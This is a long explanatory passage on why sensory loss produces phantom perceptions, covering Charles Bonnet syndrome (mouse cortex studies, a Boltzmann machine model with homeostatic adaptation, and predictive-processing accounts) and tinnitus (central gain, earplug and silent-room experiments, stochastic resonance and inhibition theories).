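In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo* (2015), Barnes, Sammons and colleagues removed one eye from adult mice and used a fluorescent marker of activity to track individual neurons in the upper layers of the visual cortex before and afterwards. Average activity recovered within two to three days, but only 52% of the excitatory neurons contributed to the recovery. The other 48% were silent after three days, compared with 32% in mice with both eyes. Inhibitory neurons did not recover. The excitatory neurons had lost some of their inhibitory connections, but the team found neither scaling nor a change in intrinsic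 excitability in these layers. *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* (2024), a study of cultured neurons, also concludes that inhibitory connections are more likely than excitatory ones to keep firing rates steady.

The recovered activity was as common in darkness as in light and did not follow the images shown to the mice, so the remaining eye was probably not driving it. Within three days, groups of neurons that had tended to fire together before the operation were active again without matching input. This is roughly what theories of CBS require, though nobody knows whether the mice saw anything.

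*Enriched binocular experience followed by sleep optimally restores binocular visual cortical responses* (2023) reports a related pattern in mice after one eye was closed. Spontaneous firing rose, while the strongest responses to images shown to that eye fell. daSilva Morgan's group suggested that the same combination might explain why people with CBS responded weakly to a checkerboard.

Some parts of the visual system don't compensate for lost input. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, visual deprivation made the neurons of young rats harder to excite. According to *Visual activity enhances neuronal excitability in thalamic relay neurons* (2025), cells connected to a closed eye needed about 82 picoamperes of current to fire, compared with 51 for cells connected to the open eye.

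Individuals may differ as well. *Time-course and mechanisms of homeostatic plasticity in layers 2/3 and 5* compared two closely related strains of mice deprived of whisker input. In one strain, responses in the upper layers of the cortex recovered within seven days, while in the other they were still at about half their normal level after 14 days. If people vary as much, that could help explain why only some people who lose their sight hallucinate.

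### A network that learns to generate pictures

Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2010) built the first computer model of CBS in *Hallucinations in Charles Bonnet Syndrome Induced by Homeostasis*, and extended it in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome: Evidence for a Generative Model in the Cortex?* (2013). They used a deep Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that learns to generate examples resembling its training data.

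The network consists of units that are either on (1) or off (0), arranged in four layers. Each unit in the lowest layer, called a visible unit, holds one pixel of a picture. The three layers above contain hidden units, whose activity represents what is in the picture. In the 2010 version, pictures measured 20 × 20 pixels and each hidden layer had 26 × 26 units. A unit in the first hidden layer connects to a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, one in the second to a patch of 13 × 13 units in the layer below, and one in the top layer to the entire layer below. Higher units therefore cover more of the picture, much as neurons in higher visual areas do.

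Each connection has a weight. If the weight is positive, a unit that is on makes its partner more likely to switch on, and if it is negative, less likely. Connections work in both directions with the same weight, so signals travel down as well as up. Each unit also has a bias, a fixed amount added to its input that makes it easier or harder to switch on. To update a unit, the program adds up the weights from all connected units that are on, adds the bias, and turns the total into a probability using the logistic function:

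P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^−(input + bias))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of +2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The program then turns the unit on with that probability and off otherwise, so the network never settles completely.

If the network runs long enough, it visits each overall pattern of on and off units with a probability proportional to e^−E, where E is the pattern's energy. Energy is low when units joined by positive weights are on together. Training adjusts the weights and biases so that patterns matching the training pictures have low energy. Reichert and colleagues used 60,000 pictures of squares and triangles in different positions, and in 2013 also 60,000 handwritten digits. They trained one pair of layers at a time, until each layer could reproduce the activity of the layer below. The training pictures had no labels.

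Reichert and colleagues modelled seeing by fixing the visible units to a picture and updating the hidden layers repeatedly, usually for 40 or 50 cycles. They then decoded the top layer into an image by transferring its state to an unadapted copy of the network and running that copy downwards once. For the shapes, they scored how well the image matched a training shape, with 1 as a perfect match. They call it a "hallucination" when the decoded image shows an object that isn't in the input. In this sense, a hallucination is a pattern of activity and need not involve any experience.

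### The rule by which units adapt

After training, each hidden unit has an average activity over all the training pictures, and the model treats this as its healthy level. When the input changes, a simple version of homeostatic plasticity shifts the unit's bias:

change in bias = rate × (target activity − current activity)

Reichert and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 and applied the rule after each batch of 100 pictures. The weights stayed fixed, so what the network had learned about shapes did not change.

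The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single unit with a target of 0.2, a bias of −3.386 and a normal input of +2. (The numbers are invented for illustration, and in the real network the input varies from picture to picture.)

| Stage | Input | Bias | Probability of being on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal input | +2 | −3.386 | 0.20 |
| Input removed | 0 | −3.386 | 0.033 |
| After adaptation | 0 | −1.386 | 0.20 |
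| Input restored | +2 | −1.386 | 0.65 |

When the input stops, the first correction is 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.033), or about 0.017. The bias reaches −2, where the activity is 0.12, after about 110 steps, and then rises ever more slowly as the unit approaches its target. Once adapted, the unit is on as often as before, but its activity no longer depends on a picture. If the input then returns, the unit is on 65% of the time, more than three times its target, until the rule lowers the bias again.

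*Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis*, by Torrado Pacheco, Bottorff and Turrigiano, reports a similar overshoot in rats. When the researchers reopened an eye that had been closed, firing in the visual cortex rose above its usual rate within 24 hours and then came back down, mainly during sleep. They link the overshoot to Hebbian plasticity, in which connections strengthen between neurons that fire together, whereas the overshoot in the worked example comes only from leftover excitability.

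The bias corresponds most closely to intrinsic excitability, which did not change in the mice that Barnes and colleagues studied. However, losing a steady inhibitory input of −2 has exactly the same effect on a unit as raising its bias by 2, so a higher bias can also represent lost inhibition. *Excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis and bifurcation control in the Wilson-Cowan model of cortical dynamics* (2025) supports the choice of rule. It simulated average activity in the cortex and found that shifting the firing threshold, the nearest equivalent of changing the bias, kept mean firing steady at any level of input.

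### What happened when the input failed

The first experiment showed that adaptation can be useful. Reichert and colleagues turned about 65% of the pixels black and measured how well the top layer represented the original shape. The score fell from 0.98 for intact pictures to 0.46, then rose to about 0.9 as the biases adapted. In the 2013 paper, a classifier reading the top layer also recovered most of its accuracy, for both shapes and digits. Adaptation helped because the damaged pictures still contained clues, and more excitable units could respond to them.

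Next, the team set all the visible units to zero. This represents a loss of input rather than darkness, because the visible units stand for signals that the early visual system has already encoded. At first the hidden layers fell quiet and the decoded images were blank. The biases rose for some time with little visible effect. Then shapes appeared abruptly, and some soon matched the training shapes almost perfectly. The decoder wasn't simply inventing them, because it had produced blank images before adaptation.

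Activity also recovered faster once the hallucinations began. A lone unit's recovery slows as it nears its target, but in the network, units that represent the same shape excite one another, so a few active units can activate the rest. The adaptation rule contains nothing about shapes. Random firing could produce organised images because the learned weights make some combinations of active units much more stable than others.

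The quiet period resembles the delay of hours or days before some people who suddenly lose their sight begin to hallucinate. However, time in the model is measured in iterations rather than hours, so the model reproduces the order of events but not their timing. It also does not easily explain why some people begin to hallucinate within a few hours.

Noise led to hallucinations more easily than blank input did. When a random 10% of the pixels were white in each picture, shapes appeared after fewer iterations and smaller changes in bias. The noise carried no information about any object, but it drove the units part of the way towards their targets. Reichert and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some patients stop hallucinating when they lose their remaining sight. If neurons can adapt only within a limited range, they might be able to compensate for noisy input but not for a complete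 lack of input. Learning is another possible reason, because when the team let the weights keep changing during blank or noisy input, the network learned to generate that input and stopped producing shapes.

One treatment Reichert and colleagues propose is to stimulate the deprived cortex with activity too unspecific to form an image. In their model, however, weak noise made hallucinations easier to produce. Stronger stimulation might still prevent them by keeping neurons near their target activity levels, so that they had nothing to compensate for, but the team did not simulate this.

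#### One unchanging picture

The network could also produce false images without losing its input. In another experiment, Reichert and colleagues showed it the same intact picture throughout adaptation. Total activity started at or above its normal level, and at first the top layer represented the picture correctly. But the units that represented it were now active too often, so their biases fell, while the other units were active too rarely, so their biases rose. Eventually the top layer represented other shapes instead, including some that shared no part with the picture.

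Signals from the picture were still reaching the upper layers. When the team modestly strengthened the upward signals, the top layer represented the right picture again. The hallucinations therefore came from a lack of variety in the input, not a lack of overall activity. It is much less certain that monotonous input could do this to a person, because people move their eyes and other kinds of plasticity might counteract the drift. The team notes that researchers have done little work on impoverished input since the 1960s.

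#### Damage to part of the system

When the team blanked only the top half of each picture, the hallucinations appeared only in that half. Their size and shape also depended on the space available. A fully deprived network tended to produce large shapes, but the partly deprived one produced mostly small ones. Every large shape it did produce was a downward-pointing triangle, the only large shape that mostly fitted the space. In the 2010 version, blanking a strip nine pixels wide on the right produced almost nothing but squares, which were the narrowest of the three shapes and otherwise the rarest. Some people with CBS may see tiny figures because only small images fit in their blind areas. If so, people with small blind areas should see them more often.

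Silencing different layers showed which parts of the network produce the images and which only support them. A network without its top layer could not learn whole shapes, so it couldn't hallucinate them. Silencing the first hidden layer from the start had much the same effect as blank input, and the upper layers adapted and produced shapes. But when the team let an intact network adapt to blank input and then temporarily silenced the first hidden layer, the hallucinations stopped.

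A real patient with damage to early visual areas had shown the same effect. The hallucinations stopped for a while when researchers used magnetic stimulation to suppress activity in those areas. The simplest version of release theory predicts the opposite, because removing even more input should release more activity. In the model, the upper layers had adapted while the lower layer was sending signals back to them, and the hallucinations depended on that exchange.

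#### Acetylcholine and drowsiness

To model drowsiness, Reichert and colleagues added a factor α, which stands for acetylcholine and sets the balance between signals from lower and higher layers. In the middle layers, the total for each unit became:

2α × (signals from below) + 2(1 − α) × (signals from above) + bias

At α = 0.5 the network works as before. At α = 0.3, the setting for drowsiness, it multiplies signals from below by 0.6 and signals from above by 1.4.

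In 2010, the team let the network adapt at 0.5 and tested it at other values along the way. At 0.3, hallucinations appeared after much less adaptation and were clearer. At 0.7, they never appeared. In 2013, the network spent half its time at a low value and half at a high one while it adapted. Hallucinations still appeared first at the low value, but weaker and less well-formed ones eventually appeared at the high value too. *The Neural Mechanisms of Charles Bonnet Syndrome* cites the 2013 paper for the claim that increased acetylcholine prevented hallucinations, but this was true only of the 2010 experiment.

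In both versions, the network at one stage hallucinated only when "drowsy". This could explain how hallucinations come and go while the eye damage stays the same. The explanation requires only normal shifts between alertness and sleepiness, not a fault in the patient's acetylcholine system. In the alternating experiment, activity was about twice as high during the drowsy phases, so the team predicted that the visual cortex is more active during hallucinations than it was during normal sight.

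### What the model leaves out

The model shows that one simple process can produce many features of CBS, but not that the brain uses that process. The pictures are tiny black-and-white shapes and digits, with no movement or scenes. The network uses the same weight for feedforward and feedback connections, which differ in the brain. It also has only one form of plasticity, whereas the animal experiments point to several.

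The model also produces hallucinations too readily. Most people with low vision do not have CBS, but depriving the model of input reliably caused hallucinations under the standard settings. Reichert and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how far their neurons can adapt, how their acetylcholine fluctuates and what kind of eye damage they have. These suggestions are reasonable, but the researchers did not fit the model to patient data, so they can't say which differences matter.

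The model also does not explain why a hallucination feels like anything. Reichert and colleagues offer only a necessary condition, that the active neurons must contain the information in the percept. Someone who hallucinates a dog sees a particular shape, texture and posture. A single unit that switches on for "dog" cannot distinguish a poodle from a dalmatian, so its activity alone could not amount to seeing either. A generative network can supply this detail, but the team does not claim that the detail is enough for experience.

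The mechanism also works for touch. Deistler, Yener and colleagues (2019) applied the same rule to robot skin in *Tactile Hallucinations on Artificial Skin Induced by Homeostasis*. They connected a small Boltzmann machine to a patch with 18 sensor cells and trained it on three triangular patterns of pressure. The decoded pattern scored 0.87 when the skin registered a trained pattern and 0.50 with blank input. After the machine adapted to blank input, the score rose moderately to 0.72, and some of the patterns remained distorted.

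Deistler and colleagues also found that the networks that lost the most accuracy with blank input regained the most through adaptation. But they calculated both the loss and the gain by subtracting the score for blank input. A low score would make both larger, so the result is less informative than it looks.

### Expectations and unreliable signals

Predictive-processing theories describe the problem in another way. Higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower ones, which return the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the actual signal. How much an error changes the percept depends on its precision, the weight the brain gives to a signal according to how reliable it takes it to be. In the simplest version, the percept is a weighted average:

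percept = (signal precision × signal + expectation precision × expectation) / (signal precision + expectation precision)

Suppose the brain expects a patch of the scene to have a brightness of 8, and the signal from the eye indicates 2. If the signal has a precision of 4 and the expectation a precision of 1, the combined estimate is 3.2, close to the signal. If eye disease reduces the signal's precision to 0.25, the estimate rises to 6.8, even though the signal and the expectation haven't changed.

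Altieri and Battaglini propose that in CBS, signals from a damaged eye carry so little weight, or precision, that they no longer correct the brain's predictions. Precision can change from moment to moment, which would explain why hallucinations come and go. It can also change without days of adaptation, so this account better explains why some people hallucinate within hours of having an eye covered than the Boltzmann machine does.

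The account has more difficulty explaining why people see the particular things they do. Someone looking at window blinds presumably doesn't expect to see wildebeest. Its defenders can reply that the relevant expectations are general ones stored in the visual cortex, such as how faces and animals look. But then something else must determine that the person sees wildebeest rather than another animal or a face, and random spontaneous activity is an obvious candidate.

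Low signal precision also can't fully explain why the images are so vivid. In the weighted average, the precision of the percept is the sum of the two precisions. It falls from 5 to 1.25 in the example above, so the brain should be less certain of what it sees. But people with CBS report images that are sharper than their remaining sight. The brain might also hold its expectations too firmly, or treat spontaneous activity as a reliable signal. A 2023 framework by Collerton and colleagues is close to the second idea. *The Neural Mechanisms of Charles Bonnet Syndrome* summarises it as proposing that hallucinations arise when attention fails to balance predictions against input and the brain misinterprets its own spontaneous activity.

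Altieri and Battaglini acknowledge that much of the case for this account comes from theory and from research on other conditions. They also describe acetylcholine in the Boltzmann machine as a regulator of precision. Reichert and colleagues, who built the machine, do not go that far. They are wary of calling this part of their model Bayesian because the network cannot estimate how reliable its input is and they set α by hand.

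The two accounts are compatible, since adaptation could supply the spontaneous activity and low precision could cause the brain to mistake it for sight. Timing might show how much each contributes. A change in precision should take effect and reverse quickly, while adaptation should take days to develop and leave the cortex overactive for a while after sight returns. The patients who stopped hallucinating within hours or days of having an eye uncovered fit a change in precision better.

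### Has a newer model replaced it?

A review by Altieri and Battaglini and *The Neural Mechanisms of Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, both from early 2026, still treat the 2013 network as the main computational evidence on CBS. The second review proposes building a successor from variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and generate a picture from such a code. Researchers could train them on detailed colour photographs, damage different parts of the networks, and compare the resulting images with patients' descriptions.

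A successor that produced better pictures would still need signals passing both ways between its layers during perception, and some form of homeostatic plasticity, before its images could test the same explanation. This exchange between layers kept the hallucinations going in Reichert and colleagues' experiments. They chose the Boltzmann machine partly because its downward signals take part in perception, unlike those of an older generative network, the Helmholtz machine, which uses them only for learning. A standard variational autoencoder also lacks the exchange, because it compresses a picture in a single upward pass and uses separate downward connections to generate one.

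## Why does hearing loss cause phantom sound?

Phantom sounds are easier to study than phantom sights because tinnitus is far more common than Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS), and researchers can induce something very like tinnitus in healthy volunteers with an earplug or a silent room. Hearing is therefore useful for testing the idea that a brain deprived of input creates percepts by amplifying its own activity.

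### How common is tinnitus?

In *Tinnitus prevalence and characteristics in the United States* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues analysed answers from 125,252 adult iPhone users. They counted people as having tinnitus if they heard it at least a few times a year, for at least a few minutes at a time. After weighting the sample to resemble the US population, they estimated that 30.8% of adults have tinnitus and 11.6% have a bothersome form. They inferred whether tinnitus was bothersome from how often people noticed it, how loud it was and how much it interfered with their hearing, rather than asking directly.

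Other estimates of tinnitus prevalence vary with the definition. *A Systematic Review on the Genetic Contribution to Tinnitus* found an average of 26.9% across population studies. Schulze and Schilling (2026), in *A Unified Theory for the Development of Tinnitus Perception and Hyperacusis*, give national figures in Europe ranging from 8.7% to 28.3%. *Exploring the therapeutic potential of bimodal stimulation for tinnitus* reports that more than 740 million adults worldwide have tinnitus and more than 120 million consider it a major problem.

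Tinnitus is much more common in people who hear badly. In the American survey, 15.8% of people who rated their hearing as excellent had tinnitus, compared with 56.1% of those who rated it as poor. Self-ratings probably exaggerate the link, because someone with constant ringing may blame it for trouble following conversations. The link looks weaker when researchers measure hearing. In the systematic review, 34.7% of people with tinnitus had a measurable hearing loss, but so did 25% of the whole population.

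The standard hearing test misses some kinds of damage. It finds the quietest tone a person can detect at each of several pitches, usually up to 8,000 vibrations per second (8 kHz), so it misses loss that affects only higher pitches. It can also miss the loss of connections between the ear's hair cells and the auditory nerve, because the remaining connections may be enough to detect a faint tone even though the nerve carries less information. Hesse, Bakay and colleagues (2016) call this "hidden hearing loss" in *Non-Monotonic Relation between Noise Exposure Severity and Neuronal Hyperactivity*.

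*Phenotypic Profiling of People With Subjective Tinnitus* cites an estimate that 20% of tinnitus patients have no hearing loss on the standard test. In *Tinnitus in normally hearing patients*, the figure was 7.4% of 744 patients at one clinic. Hidden damage may explain many of these cases, but doctors cannot count the lost connections in a living person, so there is a risk of assuming hidden damage whenever somebody has tinnitus and a normal test result.

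### Why the cause is probably in the brain

Eggermont and Roberts (2014), in *Tinnitus*, conclude that ear damage triggers most cases of tinnitus but changes in the brain generate the sound. Auerbach, Rodrigues and Salvi (2014), in *Central Gain Control in Tinnitus and Hyperacusis*, give several reasons to doubt the simplest explanation, that a damaged ear sends false signals. After hair cells are damaged, spontaneous activity in the auditory nerve stays the same or falls. Cutting the nerve often fails to stop tinnitus and sometimes makes it worse. Quiet sounds played to one ear can also mask tinnitus in the other, which would be odd if the sound came from the ear.

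Recordings from animals show that when loud noise damages the ear, the auditory nerve responds less to sound, but areas further along the auditory pathway can respond more than before. Auerbach and colleagues attribute this to an increase in central gain, the factor by which the brain's auditory pathway amplifies signals from the ear.

### How amplification could turn silence into sound

Schaette and Kempter published a series of computer models from 2006 onwards to explain how this might cause tinnitus. *Reversible Induction of Phantom Auditory Sensations through Simulated Unilateral Hearing Loss* (Schaette, Turtle and Munro, 2012) applied the same approach to earplugs. Its model divides the auditory nerve into channels for different pitches. Each channel fires spontaneously in silence and faster when there is sound, so its average rate over time depends on both its spontaneous rate and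 the sounds the person usually hears.

The auditory nerve sends signals to neurons in the cochlear nucleus, the first relay in the brainstem. If the nerve sends fewer signals, homeostatic plasticity in the model strengthens these neurons' excitatory connections and weakens their inhibitory ones until their average activity recovers. This amplifies everything the nerve sends, including its spontaneous firing.

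A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a healthy nerve fires at an average rate of 100, of which 50 is spontaneous, and that the neurons it drives aim for an average of 100. Then:

gain = target average / current average of the nerve

spontaneous output = gain × spontaneous firing of the nerve

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| State of the nerve | Average firing | Spontaneous firing | Gain | Spontaneous output |
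|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damaged, before the brain adapts | 70 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damaged, after the brain adapts | 70 | 50 | 1.43 | 71 |
| Sound-driven and spontaneous firing both down 30% | 70 | 35 | 1.43 | 50 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 0 | Any value | 0 |

With a healthy ear, silence produces an output of 50. After the brain adapts to the damage, silence produces an output of 71, a level that only a real sound would have produced before. Because the gain rises separately in each channel, the phantom sound's pitch should fall in the range where hearing is worst, which is where patients usually place it.

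As the fourth row shows, spontaneous output rises only if the nerve loses a larger proportion of its sound-driven firing than of its spontaneous firing. If both fall by the same proportion, amplification restores both to normal and there is no phantom sound. Whether people with equally poor hearing test results have tinnitus could therefore depend on the kind of damage they have.

The last row is a problem for the account. If the nerve sends nothing, multiplying its signal can't produce a sound. But tinnitus can persist after surgeons cut the nerve. *Tinnitus after Simultaneous and Sequential Bilateral Cochlear Implantation* reports that 66% to 86% of profoundly deaf patients also had it before they received an implant. Some of these patients may still have spontaneous firing in surviving nerve fibres. Without such firing, the phantom sound needs noise that arises in the brain itself.

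The visual model by Reichert and colleagues did not have this problem because its adaptation rule added to each unit's input instead of multiplying it. The difference would matter in an emulation with a dead sensory interface. If the builders had copied only the gain mechanism, a stream of zeros would leave the simulated auditory pathway silent, but the pathway might still be active if they had also copied the brain's own noise.

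### Wearing an earplug for a week

Schaette and colleagues tested the theory on 18 people aged 20 to 28 with normal hearing, who wore a silicone plug in one ear for seven days. The plugs reduced low-pitched sounds by less than 10 decibels and sounds at 3 and 4 kHz by more than 30, which is similar to mild age-related hearing loss. An earplug is a good way to test the theory because it blocks outside sound without damaging the nerve or stopping its spontaneous firing.

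Fourteen of the 18 people heard phantom sounds during the week, mostly ringing, humming or buzzing. Eleven still heard them on the seventh day, when the researchers played tones to the other ear and asked how closely each resembled the phantom. The best matches were at 8 and 12 kHz, in the high range that the plugs blocked most. When the model was given the same pattern of blocking, its spontaneous activity increased most at high pitches.

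The paper's summary says the sounds disappeared in every case when the plug came out. But according to its results section, four people were still aware of a sound in the unplugged ear at the end of that day, and one heard phantom sounds the next day. A slow fade in a few people fits the theory quite well, since a raised gain should take time to come down.

The study's two main weaknesses are that the researchers had told the volunteers they might hear phantom sounds, though without using the word "tinnitus", and that there was no comparison group. The researchers point out that people would easily notice a fake plug that let sound through. Some of the volunteers might also have heard the same sounds before the study if they had listened in a quiet enough room. Testing them in silence beforehand would have shown how much the week with the plug added.

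Animal studies give mixed support. Schaette and colleagues cite an experiment in which plugging an animal's ear for 24 hours increased excitation and reduced inhibition in the cochlear nucleus, and both changes reversed. But *Insult-induced adaptive plasticity of the auditory system* describes conflicting results in rats with one ear plugged. A startle-reflex test suggested tinnitus, but a task in which rats had learned to report sounds showed no effect.

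### Four minutes in a silent room

In 1953, Heller and Bergman put 80 people with apparently normal hearing in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb nearly all sound, and 94% heard something like tinnitus. Later studies found rates of 64% to 83%.

Denys, Cima and colleagues repeated the experiment with more careful hearing tests in *Fear influences phantom sound percepts in an anechoic room* (2022). Their volunteers sat alone in the dark for four minutes and listened. Of the 77 with usable answers, 57 (74%) heard at least one sound, most often a hiss, whistle or buzz. Some of these sounds may have had a real source, since a few people said they seemed to come from outside their heads, and the body's own noises are easier to hear in a very quiet room.

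Attention strongly affects whether people hear phantom sounds. In an earlier study, 68% of people heard them in a silent room when their task directed attention to hearing, but only 20% to 46% did when it directed attention elsewhere. Denys and colleagues expected fear to have a similar effect, so they falsely told about half of their volunteers that the room might temporarily harm their hearing. These people were more afraid but no more likely to hear sounds. However, the researchers had told everyone to listen, so fear may not have been able to increase their attention much further.

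The silent-room and earplug results probably have different explanations, though researchers often cite them together as evidence that deprivation causes phantom sound. Homeostatic plasticity takes hours or days, so it can't explain sounds that people hear within four minutes in a silent room. More likely, they are noticing spontaneous neural activity that everyday noise usually masks. If so, most people with normal hearing already have neural activity that can be heard as tinnitus.

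### Is extra gain necessary or sufficient?

Sedley (2019), in *Tinnitus*, asked whether raised gain is necessary for tinnitus, sufficient for it, or neither. Ear damage changes gain dramatically whether or not tinnitus follows. Many studies that seem to link gain to tinnitus did not compare patients with people who had the same hearing loss but no tinnitus, so they may have measured the effects of hearing loss alone. A few studies found differences between groups, but attempts to identify individuals with tinnitus from measures of gain had failed.

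*Modelling homeostatic plasticity in the auditory cortex* (2023) simulated the auditory cortex and found that homeostatic plasticity raised spontaneous activity in the channels affected by hearing loss, as the theory predicts. But these changes are not specific to phantom sound. Other researchers had already reported them as signs of hearing loss itself and of hyperacusis, a condition in which ordinary sounds seem uncomfortably loud.

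It is fairly clear that gain alone is not enough to cause tinnitus. In the American survey, about 44% of people who rated their hearing as poor had no tinnitus. Schaette's model predicts extra spontaneous activity in everyone who wears an earplug, yet four of the 18 volunteers heard no phantom sound. *Predisposition for and Prevention of Subjective Tinnitus Development* reports that the same loud noise produced signs of tinnitus in some gerbils but not in others. Schaette and colleagues suggest that a gate between the brainstem and the cortex may stop the extra activity from becoming conscious. This is plausible, but it needs independent evidence, because such a gate could explain any case where the predicted tinnitus doesn't appear.

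Whether gain is necessary to explain tinnitus depends partly on timing. Schulze and Schilling note that tinnitus can begin within seconds of a brief hearing loss. According to *Extending the Indications of Cochlear Implantation in Adults with Single-Sided Deafness*, tinnitus may return immediately or after a delay when people switch off their cochlear implants. Some amplification is also fast. Auerbach and colleagues describe an experiment in which the auditory cortex responded more strongly than normal an hour after animals heard very loud noise, while the midbrain still responded less than normal. Even an hour is too long to explain tinnitus that starts within seconds, but fast onset is weaker evidence against gain in general than against slow, homeostatic gain.

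### When the brain stops ignoring its own noise

A change in precision, the weight the brain gives a signal, could explain a fast onset. Sedley and colleagues proposed in 2016 that spontaneous activity in the auditory pathway acts as a "tinnitus precursor". The brain normally gives this activity so little weight that the person hears silence, as the brain expects. Anything that increases the activity's precision, such as close attention, could make it audible even if the activity itself doesn't change.

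The weighted average from the discussion of CBS shows how this would work. Suppose the brain expects silence (a loudness of 0) with a precision of 4, while spontaneous activity indicates a loudness of 8. If that activity has a precision of 0.25, the combined estimate is about 0.5, close to silence. If its precision rises to 4, the estimate rises to 4. The proposal for CBS was the opposite, that signals from the eye carry too little weight.

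The account fits the effect of attention in silent rooms. It can also explain why tinnitus persists, because a brain that keeps hearing a sound may begin to expect it. Sedley lists this change in expectations among the mechanisms that might be needed if gain is not enough to explain tinnitus. But researchers can't directly measure the precision that a particular brain gives to its own noise, and until they can, it will be hard to show that precision changed before the tinnitus began.

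*Sound Change Integration Error* presents another theory based on prediction. When outside sound becomes very weak, the brain becomes uncertain about what it is hearing, and the sound level it predicts gradually rises until the person hears a sound at that level. The theory implies that an earplug should cause phantom sound less readily than a silent room, since an earplug blocks less outside sound. The existing figures do not test this, because the 18 people who wore an earplug, 14 of whom heard phantom sounds, had a week to notice them.

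### Noise that helps people hear

Adding noise to a weak signal can make the signal easier to detect, an effect known as stochastic resonance. Suppose a neuron fires only when its input reaches 10, and a faint sound provides 8. The sound alone can't make the neuron fire. Adding random noise between 0 and 4 sometimes brings the total to 10, but only when the sound is present. If the noise ranges from 0 to 12, however, it can make the neuron fire without any sound.

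The Erlangen model proposes that the brainstem uses this effect all the time. The noise comes from the somatosensory system, which handles touch and body position and also sends signals to the cochlear nucleus. A feedback circuit adjusts the amount of noise based on how regular the output is. A 1 kHz tone repeats every thousandth of a second, so the circuit for that pitch compares its output with a copy delayed by that interval. Regular output suggests that a real sound is getting through, so the circuit reduces the noise. After hearing loss, the output becomes less regular and the circuit lets in more noise, which the person may hear as tinnitus.

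This mechanism could work within seconds. Since the noise doesn't come from the ear, it could also produce tinnitus after the auditory nerve has been lost, when gain has nothing to amplify. In the 2026 version, Schulze and Schilling add a slower process to explain chronic tinnitus. If somatosensory noise repeatedly activates a neuron just before a weak signal from the ear arrives, the connection that carries the noise becomes stronger, much as a dog learns to salivate at a bell that comes before food. Eventually the noise alone can make the neuron fire.

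Some evidence supports parts of the model. Krauss and Tziridis (2021), in *Simulated transient hearing loss improves auditory sensitivity*, found that gerbils detected sounds better after a temporary, simulated hearing loss. *Stochastic Resonance Controlled Upregulation of Internal Noise after Hearing Loss* points to a similar effect in people. After hearing noise with one band of pitches missing, listeners may briefly hear a phantom tone in the gap, while their hearing for nearby pitches improves by up to 13 decibels. Gain theories could also explain these improvements, so the results don't clearly favour added noise.

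Drugs that stop connections from strengthening reduced signs of tinnitus in rats exposed to loud noise, but they have not worked in patients. Schulze and Schilling suggest that patients would need the drugs soon after the damage, perhaps delivered directly to the cochlear nucleus. Their model does not itself explain why some people lose hearing but never develop tinnitus. Like Schaette and colleagues, they assume that something further along the pathway can block the activity.

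### Why people born deaf rarely have tinnitus

Knipper, van Dijk and colleagues start from a different observation in *The neural bases of tinnitus*. In a 2017 study by Lee and colleagues, none of 20 people born deaf in one ear had tinnitus on that side, whereas 30 of 44 people who lost hearing in one ear later in life did. With only 20 people, finding no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, but that is still far below the 68% in the other group. Tinnitus was also nearly absent in a group of children whose inherited deafness had probably prevented them from ever hearing.

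Knipper and colleagues attribute phantom sound after hearing loss to the weakening of inhibition that develops only with hearing. After an infant begins to hear, many auditory nerve fibres become fast, sensitive and spontaneously active. Their activity helps build a network of inhibitory neurons that sharpens hearing and keeps background firing low. If an adult later loses these fast fibres, the inhibition weakens and the neurons it restrained become overactive. Someone who has never heard doesn't develop this network, so they can't lose its inhibition.

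Knipper and colleagues think that higher gain is a healthy response to moderate hearing loss, and that tinnitus occurs when the loss is too great for the response to work. They cite studies in which people with tinnitus had weaker and later brainstem responses to sound, and weaker activity in the auditory cortex. The usual account, in which higher gain causes tinnitus, predicts stronger responses. They suggest that earlier studies found stronger responses because many participants also had hyperacusis, or because the groups did not have equal hearing.

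Inhibition can also fail quickly. In rodents, some auditory areas become overactive within minutes of deafening. A possible cause is the loss of a protein that pumps chloride out of neurons. Without enough of this protein, GABA can excite neurons instead of inhibiting them. The direct evidence for this switch after nerve damage comes from animals examined 3 to 30 days later, so nobody has shown that it happens fast enough to explain the early overactivity.

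Aazh, Parameshwarappa and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Pharmacological Approaches to Tinnitus and Hyperacusis*, raise the possibility that people born deaf do have the activity behind tinnitus but don't recognise it, because it has always been part of their experience. This is more plausible for people deaf in both ears. Lee's participants could hear with one ear, so they knew what ringing sounds like, although a constant sound present since birth might still seem like silence to them.

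A few cases also suggest that early deafness does not always prevent tinnitus. *Experience of tinnitus in adults who have severe-to-profound hearing loss* (Alzahrani, Sereda and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 publications. Two of them each described one person with tinnitus who had been deaf since before learning to speak. One had Waardenburg syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause deafness from birth. Because the review covered only people with tinnitus, it can't show how rare such cases are.

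The age at which protection ends is another difficulty. Knipper and colleagues think the inhibitory network matures within months of birth. But *Lateralization Pattern of the Weber Tuning Fork Test* cites Lee's group as finding that tinnitus was also absent in adults who had become deaf in one ear before age 20. If that is right, something that develops much later than infancy must matter too. However, tinnitus is common in children with cochlear implants when they take them off at night, so hearing loss in childhood doesn't protect everyone.

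As with sight, an accurate emulation of a hearing adult would lack this protection, because the scan would capture circuits that years of hearing had shaped.

### Where the dispute stands

The paper by Aazh and colleagues came out of an international meeting, and its authors include both Knipper and Salvi, one of the main proponents of central gain. They agree that there is still no single model of tinnitus. They see weakened inhibition as a possible link between theories based on extra activity, lost input and prediction, but do not say it resolves the debate.

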